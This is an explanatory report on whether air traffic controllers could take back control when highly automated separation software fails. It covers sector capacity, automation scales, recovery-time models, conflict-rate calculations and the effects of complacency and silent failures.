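# Whether air traffic controllers can resume control when highly automated traffic management fails

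## How controllers separate aircraft, and what higher automation would change

Air traffic control is the ground service that keeps aircraft a safe distance apart and moves them along their routes in an orderly way. Controllers follow the traffic on a display, judge which aircraft will come too close to each other, and instruct the pilots. Engineers have tried for more than five decades to automate that judgement, and two large public efforts have designed systems in which software would keep the aircraft apart while controllers supervised. One is SESAR, the European Union's research partnership for air traffic management. The other is an American effort by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the national air traffic system, and NASA, the aeronautics and space agency. Software and the equipment it runs on sometimes fail, and the usual plan is for controllers to then take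 the traffic back. It is far from clear that they could. Much of the appeal of automation is that it could carry more aircraft than people can handle, so controllers might have to take over more traffic than they can manage, after supervising it rather than directing it.

### The controller's task

En route controllers manage aircraft between airports, during cruise and the long climbs and descents before and after it. Each controller works one block of airspace, called a sector, alone or in a small team. A single center has many sectors. Hanson, Gulding and Afshar used 2015 traffic data from 42 sectors at the Miami center in *Analyzing the Operational Capacity Effects of the Monitor Alert Paramater (MAP)*.

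Two aircraft en route must normally stay either 5 nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet apart vertically, at a minimum. This requirement is called the separation minimum. A conflict is a predicted breach of it, and a loss of separation is an actual breach. Controllers work mostly on predicted events, resolving conflicts before they become losses of separation.

Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, describe how NATS, the main British air traffic provider, trains controllers. Trainees take a five-month course with about 30 simulator exercises, and instructors grade them on safety, controlling, planning, coordination, communication and personal qualities such as resilience after a mistake. Controllers need most of these even in a simple case, such as when a pilot wants to climb and another aircraft is crossing above.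 The controller can issue a clearance (an instruction that the pilot must follow) to climb to 1,000 feet below the crossing aircraft and stay at that level until the two have passed. Or the controller can turn the crossing aircraft to pass behind the climbing one, which can then climb without stopping. The better choice depends on the other traffic, and on the point and level at which the next sector has agreed to accept each aircraft. The controller hands over each aircraft when it reaches that point.

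NATS trainees also learn to leave the traffic safe after every instruction. A clearance should keep the aircraft apart even if the controller never speaks to them again. The climb that stops 1,000 feet below the other aircraft meets this standard, but a climb towards the other aircraft's level, with a plan to turn one of them two minutes later, does not. When traffic is handled this way, a radio can fail briefly or the controller can attend to something else without immediate danger. Software designers would choose whether to build in the same tolerance for interruption, and their choice would matter a great deal to anyone who had to take over.

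To do all this, controllers keep a running mental model, which they call the picture, of where each aircraft is and what it will do next. They normally build it up as aircraft enter the sector one by one, but a controller who takes over a full sector has to build it all at once.

Controllers still communicate with pilots mainly by voice radio, but data link, which carries digital messages between ground and aircraft, has spread. The FAA's *NextGen Annual Report 2022* notes the start of en route data link services at the agency's Minneapolis center and round-the-clock use at Oakland and Miami. Most of the automation that designers have in mind requires data link, since it lets a computer send a clearance without a controller reading it aloud.

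### Why workload limits a sector

Hanson and colleagues explain that the number of aircraft in a sector is usually limited by how many controllers can safely manage, and only rarely by the space needed to separate them. Sector capacity, the number of aircraft that a sector may hold or accept in a given time, is therefore mostly a measure of human workload.

The FAA's working number for it is the Monitor Alert Parameter, or MAP. From 1995 until early 2019 the agency derived the MAP from one quantity, the average time that aircraft spent in the sector. The FAA's order *Facility Operation and Administration* (2014) contains the table: an average of 3 minutes gave a MAP of 5 aircraft, 6 minutes gave 10, and anything from 11 minutes upwards gave 18. Behind the table lay an assumption that each aircraft needs 36 seconds of a controller's time, so that

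MAP = average time in the sector ÷ 36 seconds.

For an average stay of 6 minutes, the formula gives 10 aircraft. At 36 seconds each, they in effect take up all of the controller's time. The FAA capped the baseline at 18 and let its facilities raise or lower it by 3, or by more if the sector's staff and the traffic managers agreed.

Many descriptions of American airspace still give this table as the rule, but the FAA has dropped it. In its notice *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters* (FAA, 2018), the agency explained that the method ignored the workload and complexity of particular sectors and how these change over time, and that it applied only to single sectors, although facilities often combine several. Hanson and colleagues had made much the same complaint. A sector where two streams of traffic merge needs more than 36 seconds per aircraft, and one where all aircraft fly in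 the same direction at a steady level needs less, so the old formula could overload the first and restrict traffic unnecessarily in the second. The flight times were also less reliable than they appeared, since in one Miami sector the average for a single hour differed from the twelve-hour average by as much as 49 percent.

Under the FAA's current rule, *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter*, a workload-based model sets the baseline, and facilities adjust it for storms, turbulence or broken navigation aids. The old table is still a fair guide to how many aircraft a controller can manage by hand, perhaps five in a small sector and somewhere in the high teens in a large one.

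The Monitor Alert Parameter (MAP) triggers an alert when the forecast number of aircraft in a sector approaches or exceeds it, but it has never been a hard limit. Traffic managers, who oversee the flow across many sectors and do not talk to aircraft, decide how to respond. They may accept the load for a short time, split the sector in two, or add a controller. If that is not enough, they can space incoming aircraft further apart, reroute some, or hold departures on the ground.

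These remedies need advance notice. The FAA tells its facilities to look at least an hour ahead and recommends an hour and a half to two and a half hours. That gives managers time to keep some aircraft out of a sector that is forecast to be overloaded. But if software that was separating a sector's traffic failed, the aircraft would already be there.

### Degrees of automation

The National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, defined automation broadly in *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) as a device or system that does all or part of what a human operator used to do. It used a ten-step scale to rank the ways of dividing a decision between person and machine.

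| Step | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, and ignores the human |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human if it "decides to" |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human on request |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 6 | Acts unless the human vetoes in a limited time |
| 5 | Acts on its suggestion if the human approves |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
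| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 1 | Gives no help; the human does everything |

The steps are qualitative, so step 8 is not twice as much automation as step 4. For anyone who might have to take over, the important change probably comes between steps 5 and 6. Up to step 5, a human must agree before anything happens, so the controller has at least looked at every clearance. At step 6 the system acts unless the controller objects, and from step 7 an aircraft may be turning before the controller knows of it.

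This scale covers only decisions. The National Research Council put information gathering on a separate scale because a system can automate one much more than the other. A display can automate much of the looking and calculating, by hiding irrelevant aircraft or working out how soon two others will meet, while the controller still decides what to do.

The Council also proposed keeping tasks with greater uncertainty and risk at lower levels of automation. Software might hand an aircraft to the next controller by itself, since the result is predictable and the risk is low. The result of a clearance is less certain, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly.

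Its list of controllers' weaknesses starts with monitoring for rare, unexpected events and also includes limited working memory and difficulty projecting complicated flight paths. Controllers are good at solving problems when accurate information stays in front of them, and at working things out with colleagues and pilots. A controller supervising reliable automation would spend most of a shift monitoring for rare events and would need those strengths mainly when something failed.

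SESAR plans automation well beyond the Council's limit. *A.3. Automation roadmap*, from the SESAR Joint Undertaking (JU), which runs the programme, defines levels of automation partly by the human's role. At level 1, the human is an "enhanced decision-maker" who sees all the feasible options and makes every decision. At level 2, the "director" receives one optimal solution, improves it where necessary and makes the final decision. At level 3, the "supervisor" decides which aircraft or situations the automation will manage, handles the rest, and can override the software. At level 4, the "safeguarder" oversees a system that runs fully autonomously.

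Levels 1 and 2 correspond roughly to steps 2 to 5 on the American scale. Level 3 has no close counterpart there, because the ten steps describe a single decision, while the European supervisor allocates whole aircraft to either a controller or the software. A controller might be handling eight flights by hand while the software handled another fifteen. If the software stopped, the controller would have to take on those fifteen as well as the original eight.

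The roadmap provides for handback, the transfer of traffic from automation to a human controller. When a level 4 system detects that it may be about to leave the conditions it can manage, it suggests a return to level 3 or lower. This is sensible for a system that is still working and can recognise when it is nearing its limits, but it does not help when the system stops or goes wrong without detecting a problem.

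SESAR JU expects European air traffic management to operate at automation level 0 by 2030, level 2 by 2035, and level 4 for certain phases of flight by 2045. By then, machines would handle routine exchanges with each other, and voice would no longer be the main means of communication. Controllers would also cover wider areas and be qualified for the system they operate rather than for specific sectors. This would make it easier to move staff to where the traffic is, but a controller who has to work a sector manually might know its routes and usual trouble spots less well than controllers do today.

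### What is in service now

Operational systems remain far from the upper levels of automation. Carvell and colleagues, whose Project Bluebird tests AI agents on an adapted version of the NATS course, wrote in January 2026 that no existing system automates the controller's decisions. They said today's tools identify possible conflicts and predict flight paths but don't suggest what to do. Their claim about suggestions may be slightly too strong. The trade newsletter Momberger Airport Information reported the launch in March 2024 of LORD, a "decision-support tool" for controllers at the Maastricht Upper Area Control Centre, run by EUROCONTROL, the European intergovernmental air traffic organisation. Controllers still make the decisions when they use a tool of this kind.

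Maastricht is also home to ARGOS, the prototype that Carvell and colleagues consider the closest anyone has come to automating those decisions. According to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*, the system would show controllers the conflict-free solutions, propose the best of them, and in some conditions, such as night traffic, carry them out itself. It was still a prototype in the summer of 2026. EUROCONTROL signed a contract for more programming work on 23 July, according to its contract notice, *Provision of Time-based support for ARGOS PROTO JavaScript Programmer for MUAC* (2026).

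Peter Hendrickx's *Advanced Automation in ATC at EUROCONTROL Maastricht UAC* compares two routes to full automation. The usual one is to automate more and more functions in all kinds of traffic. Hendrickx argues that this inevitably leads through a stage in which the machine makes the decisions and operators monitor it. For ARGOS, Maastricht chose instead to automate basic situations completely and then widen the range, with controllers working on the complex ones. SESAR's level 3 supervisor would have to consider aircraft in both basic and complex situations, so the two programmes differ somewhat on what the human should do before full automation.

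Some details of ARGOS affect the traffic a controller would inherit from it. Hendrickx lists a requirement for conflict-free traffic with spacing of 5 nautical miles at zero minutes, 6 at one minute and 8 at eight minutes. This seems to mean that predicted spacing must grow the further ahead the software predicts, presumably to allow for error. If every clearance met that standard, a controller would have some minutes after a sudden stop before aircraft came into conflict, much as with the NATS method. The software would also send its clearances by data link and compare them with data the aircraft sends back, which partly addresses the National Research Council's concern about pilots who do not comply. If ARGOS ran alone only in light night traffic, one controller could probably work all of it by hand, provided somebody was at the position. Taking over would be harder if the range of "basic"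 situations later widened to include busy hours.

The best-known AI system in American air traffic management, SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories), does a different job, which is to predict congestion and suggest other routes. The FAA put it into national use on 10 November 2026, and *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide* (Ryan, 2026) reports that it covers all 22 en route centers. According to the news site iAfrica, the software combines about 200 streams of data, including weather, flight paths and controller staffing, and a specialist team near Washington reviews the results. The team sends recommendations to the FAA's command centre, which passes them on to controllers. The FAA says that in a first trial around Washington, SMART helped to reroute 180 flights and saved each an average of 10 minutes.

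Phillip Buckendorf, whose company Air Space Intelligence built SMART, told NPR that "this is not about automating air traffic control" (*Do AI and air traffic control mix?*, carried by KUNR). He has a commercial interest in reassuring people, but the chain of review supports his claim, because SMART advises the traffic managers who respond to MAP alerts, and controllers still separate the aircraft. House Democrats raised different concerns when they asked for an audit in October 2026, citing limited training and the risk that the software could "hallucinate" safety-critical information, iAfrica reports. Bad advice could send too many aircraft into one sector. But if SMART stopped, managers would lose a forecast and controllers would continue to separate aircraft.

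No operational controller has yet had to take traffic back from software that was making the separation decisions. Researchers have studied such failures in simulators, where they can choose when the software stops and nobody gets hurt, but participants may well suspect that something will go wrong.

### Resuming control of what, and how soon

Whether controllers can resume control depends first on the amount of traffic. The manual capacity share is the traffic that controllers can work by hand divided by the traffic that the automated sector carries. If a controller can work 18 aircraft in a sector and automation has raised the number to 36, the share is one half. By the FAA's old rule of thumb, each aircraft needs 36 seconds of the controller's attention but would get only 18 if the automation failed, and skill and alertness could not make up the difference. At three times the manual load,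 the upper end of what NASA has simulated for its automated separation concept, the share falls to a third. If automation only relieved controllers of routine work and left the traffic unchanged, the share would stay at one, and the only problem would be keeping controllers attentive and in practice.

More controllers could raise the share, since managers can split an overloaded sector. But those controllers would have to be available and qualified for the airspace, and each would need to build a picture of the new, smaller sector. Dave Riley, a former FAA controller, told NPR in the same KUNR report that a staffing shortage already forces many controllers to work mandatory overtime. Keeping spare controllers as a fallback would also mean paying them in years when nothing fails, even though one reason to automate is to need fewer staff.

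Recovery also depends on time. The recovery response time is how long the controller takes to notice the failure, rebuild a mental picture of the traffic and act correctly. It has to be shorter than the time available, which runs from the failure to the first loss of separation if nobody acts. A controller has a real chance if the software has left the traffic safe for eight minutes, but may have none if the traffic needs a new instruction every thirty seconds, even when there are few aircraft.

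How hard it is to take over also depends on how the automation fails. In the easiest case, the separation software stops, an alarm sounds, and radar, radio and data link all keep working. A controller who also loses data link must speak to each aircraft in turn on one frequency. It may be worse if the software keeps running and issues a wrong clearance among many right ones, because the controller must first notice the failure.

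Engineers can estimate how often some of these failures will occur, but the National Research Council advised extreme caution in using these estimates. Failure rates for software and human operators are especially hard to estimate, and the analysis misses some events entirely. The Council gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power supply to the New York approach control facility with a backhoe.

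On 13 November 2026, three days after SMART went national, communications failures led to a ground stop across the United States. Officials and the developer say that SMART had nothing to do with it. A ground stop is the simplest remedy, but it only keeps new aircraft out of the sky and does not separate those already in a sector, which a controller would have to take back. A controller might well manage 12 of them with a clear alarm, working radios and five minutes, but would have almost no chance with 36 aircraft and one minute. Designers who name the controller as their fallback need to state which of these situations they are planning for.

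## Time needed and time available when the automation fails

In its 1998 report, a National Research Council panel combined the controller's recovery time and the time the traffic allows in a single model. The FAA had asked for the study at a time of concern that automation would leave controllers unable to act as the backup. The panel assumed that controllers must remain able to step in when part of the software fails, and even to take over completely. Its model is a diagram with arrows that run from automation, through the traffic and the controller, to the two times. Each arrow is marked plus if more of one thing brings more of the next, minus if it brings less, and zero if it makes no difference.

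### From automation to the two times

The arrow from automation to capacity has a plus sign because handling more traffic is one of the main reasons to automate. The arrow to traffic density can have a plus or a zero, since software that spreads out bunches of aircraft lets a sector handle more flights in a day without packing them more closely at any moment. The arrow to complexity has a plus because automated planning can give each aircraft a path that suits its own performance, so flights leave the standard routes and the traffic pattern changes from day to day. Controllers base their mental picture of the traffic partly on the lasting features of a sector, so the panel wanted new routes to stay in place once introduced.

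Higher traffic density reduces the time available. Aircraft that fly closer together reach each other sooner, and the controller has fewer safe solutions because a turn away from one aircraft may lead towards another. The panel noted that if the aircraft are close enough, there is no solution.

Automation can raise or lower situation awareness, the researchers' measure of the controller's picture of the traffic. More complex traffic lowers it directly, and denser traffic lowers it by adding to the work of monitoring. But a display that projects flight paths in space and time can make the traffic easier to understand, and automation that makes a heavy workload manageable leaves controllers more attention for the picture. The panel did not accept the common assumption that automation always reduces awareness. Later experiments have measured awareness directly.

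Automation lowers manual skill because people forget what they do not practise, but the panel did not know how quickly controllers would lose theirs. The panel also thought that controllers whose software predicts conflicts might get worse at projecting flight paths in their heads but better at solving the conflicts, because they would have better information.

Less awareness and less skill both lengthen recovery response time. The panel expected this time to vary as well with the individual, the help available from colleagues, the complexity of the problem and how far the controller expected a failure. Controllers' expectation of failure may be a weakness. Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, reviewed the research for EUROCONTROL and interviewed about 30 staff at four European centres. At one centre, newer controllers had learned that a total loss of radar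 was impossible, so nobody had trained them for it. American accident investigators had found a related problem at en route centers, where controllers lacked proficiency with one of their backup computer systems (NTSB, *Air Traffic Control Equipment Outages*, 1996).

The panel drew the result as a graph with two lines. As automation increases, recovery response time goes up and the time available goes down. If the lines cross, controllers can no longer recover in time. The panel called the recovery line "plausible, but hypothetical" and had no data to express either line in seconds. Six years later, Shorrock and Straeter still described a similar model by the psychologist Christopher Wickens as hypothetical.

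Some experimental evidence supports the direction of the recovery line. Shorrock and Straeter cite 1999 work by Endsley and Kaber in which people took longest to recover when the automation had been making the decisions, and recovered fastest when they had been choosing the actions themselves and the system had only carried them out.

Designers can decide how much to raise traffic separately from how many decisions to automate, which a single scale from less to more automation obscures. If automation only relieved controllers at today's traffic levels, the time available would stay about the same. If it raised traffic but left every decision to controllers, the time available would shrink, but recovery might not take much longer. When designers raise traffic and also take decisions away from controllers, as in NASA's automated separation concept, the time available shrinks and the time needed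 grows.

### Adding up the recovery time

The panel argued that the safety consequences of a failure depend on the margin between the two times:

margin = time available − recovery response time

The second term is easier to examine in parts:

recovery response time = noticing + rebuilding the picture + deciding + transmitting

In an invented example, a controller might need 20 seconds to notice that the software has stopped, 60 to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic, 20 to decide on a clearance and 10 to transmit it, for a total of 110 seconds. If the first loss of separation is due three minutes after the software stops, the margin is 70 seconds. The pilot must then respond, and the aircraft must turn or change level, before the spacing improves. If this takes 40 seconds, 30 are left. Separation can therefore be lost even when the controller transmits the clearance with a small margin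 remaining.

Shorrock and Straeter divide recovery in much the same way, into detection, interpretation and mitigation, but they point out that the steps don't always come in that order. A controller may stop an aircraft's climb before finding out what went wrong. The simple sum overstates the time needed when steps overlap like this, and understates it when the first clearance is wrong and the controller has to issue another.

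Controllers can also restore some service well before engineers restore the equipment. In January 1999, a routine test of the power supply at the Seattle en route center interrupted the power for less than a second. The main and backup radar displays failed, and so did the communications system, which took more than half an hour to reload. Radar displays came back between 45 and 75 minutes later, depending on the sector. Controllers restored a limited service within a few minutes, using an emergency radio system and paper strips with the details of each flight. The margin between time needed and time available depended on those few minutes rather than on the repair time. But these controllers had been directing the traffic themselves until the power failed, so they already had a mental picture of it. A controller supervising automation might have had to build that picture without a radar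 display.

Waiting to see whether a system recovers also uses up available time. Engineers sometimes do nothing at first, because some faults clear by themselves. One of the centres that Shorrock and Straeter visited declares manual operations if its flight data system has not recovered six minutes after the first sign of trouble. That wait is reasonable for a system that supplies flight plans and prints strips, but it could easily exceed the total time available if the failed software was keeping aircraft apart.

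The transmitting step looks short because it covers only one clearance. If data link had also failed, calling 45 aircraft by voice at 10 seconds each would take seven and a half minutes.

### Why the median is a poor guide

To judge whether a design is safe, engineers need a figure for recovery response time, such as the median from a simulator trial. The National Research Council warned policy makers that a model based on median times can have very different implications from one based on the longest times, and it wanted designers to justify their choice.

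A safety case has to cover the half of controllers who take longer than the median to recover, as well as those who are faster. In another invented example, ten controllers recover in 40, 50, 55, 60, 65, 75, 80, 95, 130 and 200 seconds, so the median is 70 seconds. If 90 seconds are available, the median leaves 20 seconds to spare, but three of the ten controllers act too late.

The time available also varies, and the panel's arrows suggest that it will often be shortest when controllers need the most time. Dense traffic both reduces the time available and makes it harder for controllers to rebuild their picture of the situation, so a calculation that treats the two times as independent will be too optimistic. To supply the missing data, the panel recommended studying how people respond to rare emergencies when their awareness is reduced and their skills have faded. It also recommended that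 recovery not depend on skills that automation is likely to erode, which is hard to reconcile with a plan for controllers to go back to separating aircraft by hand.

### How failures differ

The National Research Council listed four ways in which failures differ: severity, time course, the number of components involved, and the conditions at the time. Each changes a different part of the margin between the time needed and the time available.

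The severity of a failure is its effect on safety. A failed console light hardly matters, a failed radar display is more serious, and a loss of power to a whole facility is worse still. For separation software, severity depends largely on which functions stop. If the software no longer suggests solutions but still predicts conflicts, the controller has some help in understanding the traffic situation. If both functions stop, the controller has to find the conflicts as well as solve them.

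A failure can also be abrupt, intermittent or gradual. An abrupt failure gives the controller no time to prepare, but it is easy to notice. An intermittent one is hard to diagnose because the system may be working again by the time somebody checks it. A gradual one may go unnoticed for a long time, and a controller who notices it late may have no margin left. The panel gave the example of a cruise ship that ran aground off Nantucket after its satellite navigation failed without any obvious sign. The ship slowly went off course, and the crew did not check other sources of position.

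Shorrock and Straeter expected a larger share of faults to be subtle as hardware grew more reliable and software took on more of the work. Staff told them of a fault that swaps the labels of two aircraft on the display. A controller may discover it only when one aircraft seems to follow an instruction meant for the other. In that case the controller has a wrong picture of the traffic and needs to correct it before any clearance is safe.

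When several components fail, the failures may be independent or share a cause. The panel considered independent failures extremely rare, and particularly difficult to diagnose for that reason. A shared cause, such as a loss of power, can disable both the main system and its backup. On a busy evening in July 2000, the Sydney control system lost its main and backup power for about two minutes, and the computers needed another ten to restart. The fallback was for pilots to talk to each other and fly holding patterns set in advance. Duplicate equipment protects against a shared cause only if the duplicates are kept separate. One of the European centres kept its duplicates in two equipment rooms on different power supplies, while another kept them in the same cabinets.

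The fourth difference, the conditions at the moment of failure, is mostly a matter of how much traffic there is. The panel contrasted a radar failure in a saturated sector with one in an empty sector at three in the morning. One European centre lost all its radar for 100 seconds in the early hours, with no effect on the service and no incident reports. A computer failure at the British provider NATS came at a busier time, starting at 14:44 on Friday 12 December 2014, shortly before Christmas, according to the report of the independent enquiry, *NATS system failure*. By 14:48 NATS had told Gatwick airport to stop all departures. It began to lift its restrictions at 15:55 and removed the last one at 20:30.

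Subotic, Schuster and colleagues (2014), in *Controller recovery from equipment failures in air traffic control*, proposed a framework for quantifying the context of a recovery. Without such numbers, a claim that controllers can recover from a failure means little, because the same fault could leave them ten minutes to spare one night and none the next afternoon.

### What more aircraft do to the margin

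The panel's model gives density a minus sign but does not specify how strong the effect is. It is probably stronger than most people would guess, because a conflict involves a pair of aircraft, and the number of pairs grows faster than the number of aircraft. N aircraft make N × (N − 1) ÷ 2 pairs, so 15 aircraft make 105 pairs, 30 make 435, and 45 make 990, more than nine times as many as 15 make.

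Researchers at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, working at first with NASA, have used this in their models of sector capacity. Welch, Andrews and colleagues (2007), in *Macroscopic Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity*, started from the idea that each sector has a maximum traffic density that its team can handle safely. Cho, Welch and Underhill (2011), in *Analytical Workload Model for Estimating En Route Sector Capacity in Convective Weather*, give the rate of conflicts as

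conflict rate = 2 × N² × Mh × Mv × V ÷ Q

where Mh and Mv are the smallest acceptable distances between two aircraft, horizontally and vertically, V is the mean speed at which pairs approach each other, and Q is the volume of the sector.

The formula can be derived by treating one aircraft of a pair as fixed while the other flies past at speed V. They conflict if the second passes within Mh of the first horizontally and within Mv vertically. In an hour, the conflict zone around the moving aircraft sweeps out a volume 2Mh wide, 2Mv high and V long. Dividing this volume by Q gives the expected number of conflicts per hour for one pair, and multiplying by the number of pairs, close to N² ÷ 2, gives the formula.

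Suppose a sector is 100 nautical miles square and 10,000 feet deep, with the usual separation minimum of 5 nautical miles or 1,000 feet and an average closing speed of 500 knots. Each pair of aircraft will then come into conflict once every ten hours on average. Suppose also that a controller needs one minute to solve each conflict, and that the software had been solving each one only at the last moment, so that losses of separation begin at this rate as soon as it stops.

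| Aircraft | Pairs | Conflicts per hour | Average time to the first loss of separation | Minutes of work per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 105 | 10.5 | 5 min 43 s | 10.5 |
| 30 | 435 | 43.5 | 1 min 23 s | 43.5 |
| 45 | 990 | 99 | 36 s | 99 |

If a controller needs two minutes to notice the failure and rebuild the picture, regardless of traffic, and another minute to solve the first conflict, the recovery response time is three minutes. The average margin is then 2 minutes 43 seconds with 15 aircraft, but it is negative with 30. Here too, the averages understate the risk. If conflicts arise at random, the first loss of separation comes within three minutes in about 41 percent of failures with 15 aircraft, 89 percent with 30 and 99 percent with 45.

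One controller has to solve the conflicts one at a time, so a late start on one can delay those that follow. If the conflicts came at even intervals, a controller with 15 aircraft would solve every one in time. With 30, the first five would be late before the controller caught up. With 45, the controller would never catch up, because 1.65 conflicts would fall due each minute and the controller would solve only one. Ten minutes after the failure, 16 would have fallen due and the controller would have solved eight.

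Conflicts that arise at random sometimes come in clusters, which makes the queue longer. Even after the controller has cleared the initial backlog, the standard formula for a queue with a fixed service time gives an average wait of about 6 seconds with 15 aircraft and 79 seconds with 30. With 45 aircraft, the queue grows without limit.

Cho and colleagues also count the time the controller spends regularly scanning the traffic and transferring aircraft at the sector's boundaries, both of which grow in proportion to the number of aircraft. A sector reaches capacity when all these tasks together fully occupy the team (Welch, 2008). In the example with 30 aircraft, conflicts alone take up almost three quarters of one controller's time, so the real limit would probably be lower than 30.

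The number of aircraft has a weaker effect in large sectors, because the conflict rate falls as sector volume rises. Welch (2015) found that conflict work dominates in very small sectors. In large ones, tasks that grow in proportion to the number of aircraft matter more. Welch also considered the FAA's old cap of 18 aircraft too low for many large sectors. Storms raise the conflict rate because they leave less usable airspace. If the automation fails during a storm, the controller could therefore have less time than the aircraft count alone would suggest.

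### Where real traffic differs from random traffic

The calculation treats aircraft as flying in random directions at random heights, but today's traffic is more orderly. Aircraft that follow each other along a route at similar speeds have a closing speed near zero, and level aircraft at different heights don't conflict. Most of the 435 pairs among 30 aircraft may therefore never need attention. The remaining conflicts tend to occur where routes cross or merge, which helps a controller who knows the sector find them. But the panel expected automation to move traffic off these standard routes. If it did, the calculation could be more accurate for an automated sector than for a present-day one.

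The example also assumed that the software had solved nothing in advance. If it had instead removed every conflict for the next eight minutes, the furthest look-ahead in the requirement for ARGOS, the Maastricht prototype, a controller who started work two minutes after the failure would have six minutes before the next conflict could occur. With evenly spaced conflicts, 30 aircraft would cause no losses of separation. With 45, the controller would first be late with the sixteenth conflict, about 18 minutes after the failure, unless enough aircraft had left the sector by then. This assumes that the controller can find conflicts more than six minutes ahead without the software, although projecting flight paths is one of the weaknesses on the Council's list.

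How much of this time a controller gets depends on the clearances the software sent before it failed. The controller has the full eight minutes if those clearances are safe without further instructions, as NATS trainees learn to make theirs. But some clearances may rely on a later turn instruction that the software can no longer send. Traffic with many such clearances could lose separation sooner than random traffic would, even if the software's display had shown no conflicts.

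## Noticing a failure and regaining the traffic picture

A supervisor taking over from software has to notice that it has failed and then rebuild a picture of the traffic, most of which a controller who had been directing the aircraft would already have. Researchers describe supervisors who no longer act on the traffic as out of the loop, and these supervisors notice problems later and understand them more slowly.

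Several of the experiments behind this idea tested a different reform, a 1990s proposal called free flight. Pilots would choose their own routes and keep their aircraft apart, and controllers would intervene only if aircraft got too close together. *Effect of free flight conditions* (Endsley, Mogford and colleagues, 1997) called free flight a major change in how controllers handle aircraft that could make much fuller use of the airspace. The National Research Council suggested that designers of controllers' workstations might face the same problems whether controllers lost authority to pilots or to software. Free-flight experiments are therefore a reasonable substitute for trials of automated separation, though not an exact one, because free-flight pilots would continue to keep their aircraft apart if a computer on the ground failed.

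### Why supervisors notice late

The failure a supervisor watches for is very rare. Endsley and Rodgers (1997) report in *Distribution of Attention, Situation Awareness, and Workload* that American en route centers handled about 37 million aircraft in 1993 and recorded 430 controller errors that broke the separation minimum, or one for about every 86,000 aircraft. Software that replaced the controllers' decisions would have to do at least as well.

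Suppose the software handles ten conflicts an hour and misses one in every 10,000. A controller who supervised it for 1,000 hours a year would encounter one miss a year on average. If the misses occurred at random, more than a third of controllers would encounter none in a given year.

Berberian, Ohneiser and colleagues (2017), in *MINIMA project*, reviewed the research for a European project on the effects of monitoring highly automated traffic. They report that people cannot sustain their attention for hours, and that over time they get worse at picking out infrequent, unpredictable signals from irrelevant ones. Boredom adds to the problem by making distraction more likely.

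A second reason controllers notice failures late is trust. Psychologists call it complacency when a person relies on a system more than its competence justifies, and Berberian and colleagues associate it especially with the period before the person has seen the system fail. The word sounds like a criticism of character, which seems unfair. A controller who has watched software solve 10,000 conflicts correctly has good grounds for expecting it to solve the next one, and would waste much effort by checking each solution as if it were probably wrong. However, reasonable and excessive trust lead to the same behaviour until the system fails.

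Berberian and colleagues cite an analysis by Mosier and collaborators of incident reports in NASA's voluntary reporting database. Of the incidents in which the analysts suspected over-reliance on automation, 77 percent probably also involved a lapse of vigilance. This suggests that trust and inattention usually occur together, which makes it hard to treat one without the other. The figure can't show how often over-reliance leads to trouble, because it covers only incidents where over-reliance was already suspected.

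Expectation also affects what people see when they do look, and the National Research Council lists this among controllers' weaknesses. A controller who expects an aircraft to level off at 33,000 feet may glance at its label, see roughly the right digits and move on, even though the aircraft is still climbing.

Controllers can also miss information because they are busy with other tasks. Endsley and Rodgers describe a 1996 study by Jones and Endsley of 33 incidents in which controllers had lost awareness of part of the situation. In about 17 of them, the controller had failed to monitor or observe available information. Distraction by another task accounted for nine of those failures, heavy workload for three and poor vigilance for two. The proportions are rough because the reports came from volunteers, and from towers and approach units as well as en route centers. These controllers were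 also actively directing traffic, and a bored controller supervising automation might have more trouble staying vigilant.

Even so, the prominence of distraction is a concern for SESAR's level 3, where the controller would share the traffic with the software. The controller would probably focus on the aircraft under manual control, which would need attention every minute, and neglect the automated ones, which might need none for months.

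A supervisor may see something odd and still not act. In *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, Dekker and Woods studied what they call management by exception, in which aircraft have more freedom and the controller deals only with exceptions. They briefed working controllers, pilots and dispatchers on the rules of such a system and examined how they would manage it. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it and may disrupt traffic that would have sorted itself out, but waiting for clear evidence may leave little time to act. The delay before a correct action can therefore include time when the controller has noticed the problem but still assumes the software may be handling it.

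### Failures that give no alarm

When separation software stops and a loud alarm sounds, the controller notices in a few seconds. Without an alarm, the controller has to infer the failure from the traffic, and the first visible sign may be two aircraft already close together.

Berberian and colleagues give two examples from the cockpit. In the 1980s, one engine of a Boeing 747 gradually lost power while the autopilot compensated. The aircraft seemed to the crew to be flying normally until the autopilot could no longer compensate. The jet then stalled and fell thousands of feet before they recovered it. In 1987, a Northwest Airlines MD-80 crashed at Detroit after its crew tried to take off without setting the flaps and slats. The crew relied on an automatic warning that should have sounded but had failed.

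The two failures were silent for different reasons. On the 747, working automation hid a fault elsewhere. Separation software could similarly hide a problem such as a bad wind forecast by repeatedly correcting for it, so that the traffic looked normal until the software ran out of safe solutions. At Detroit, the device that should have revealed a mistake gave no signal, and the crew had no way to tell whether it was silent because nothing was wrong or because the warning had failed.

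The same ambiguity affects any tool that detects conflicts, because a missed conflict looks the same on the display as no conflict. Designers can make the tool more sensitive so that it misses fewer conflicts, but it then produces more false alarms, which are at least visible, though they irritate controllers.

Ulla Metzger and Raja Parasuraman tested this with experienced, fully qualified controllers in two simulated free-flight experiments, published in 2005. In the first, the controllers performed better and had a lower mental workload when they used a reliable aid that identified conflicts between aircraft. In the second, the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers were better at detecting a particular conflict manually than with the automation.

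The aid probably reduces workload and worsens the detection of missed conflicts for the same reason: controllers stop looking for conflicts themselves. A controller can detect a conflict that the software misses only by looking independently of the aid, and a controller who keeps doing that saves little work. The experiment tested the detection of only one conflict, so it cannot reliably show how often controllers would overlook such conflicts. But it used qualified controllers rather than students, and its result follows from how the aid changes the task, so there is no obvious reason to expect experience to prevent the problem.

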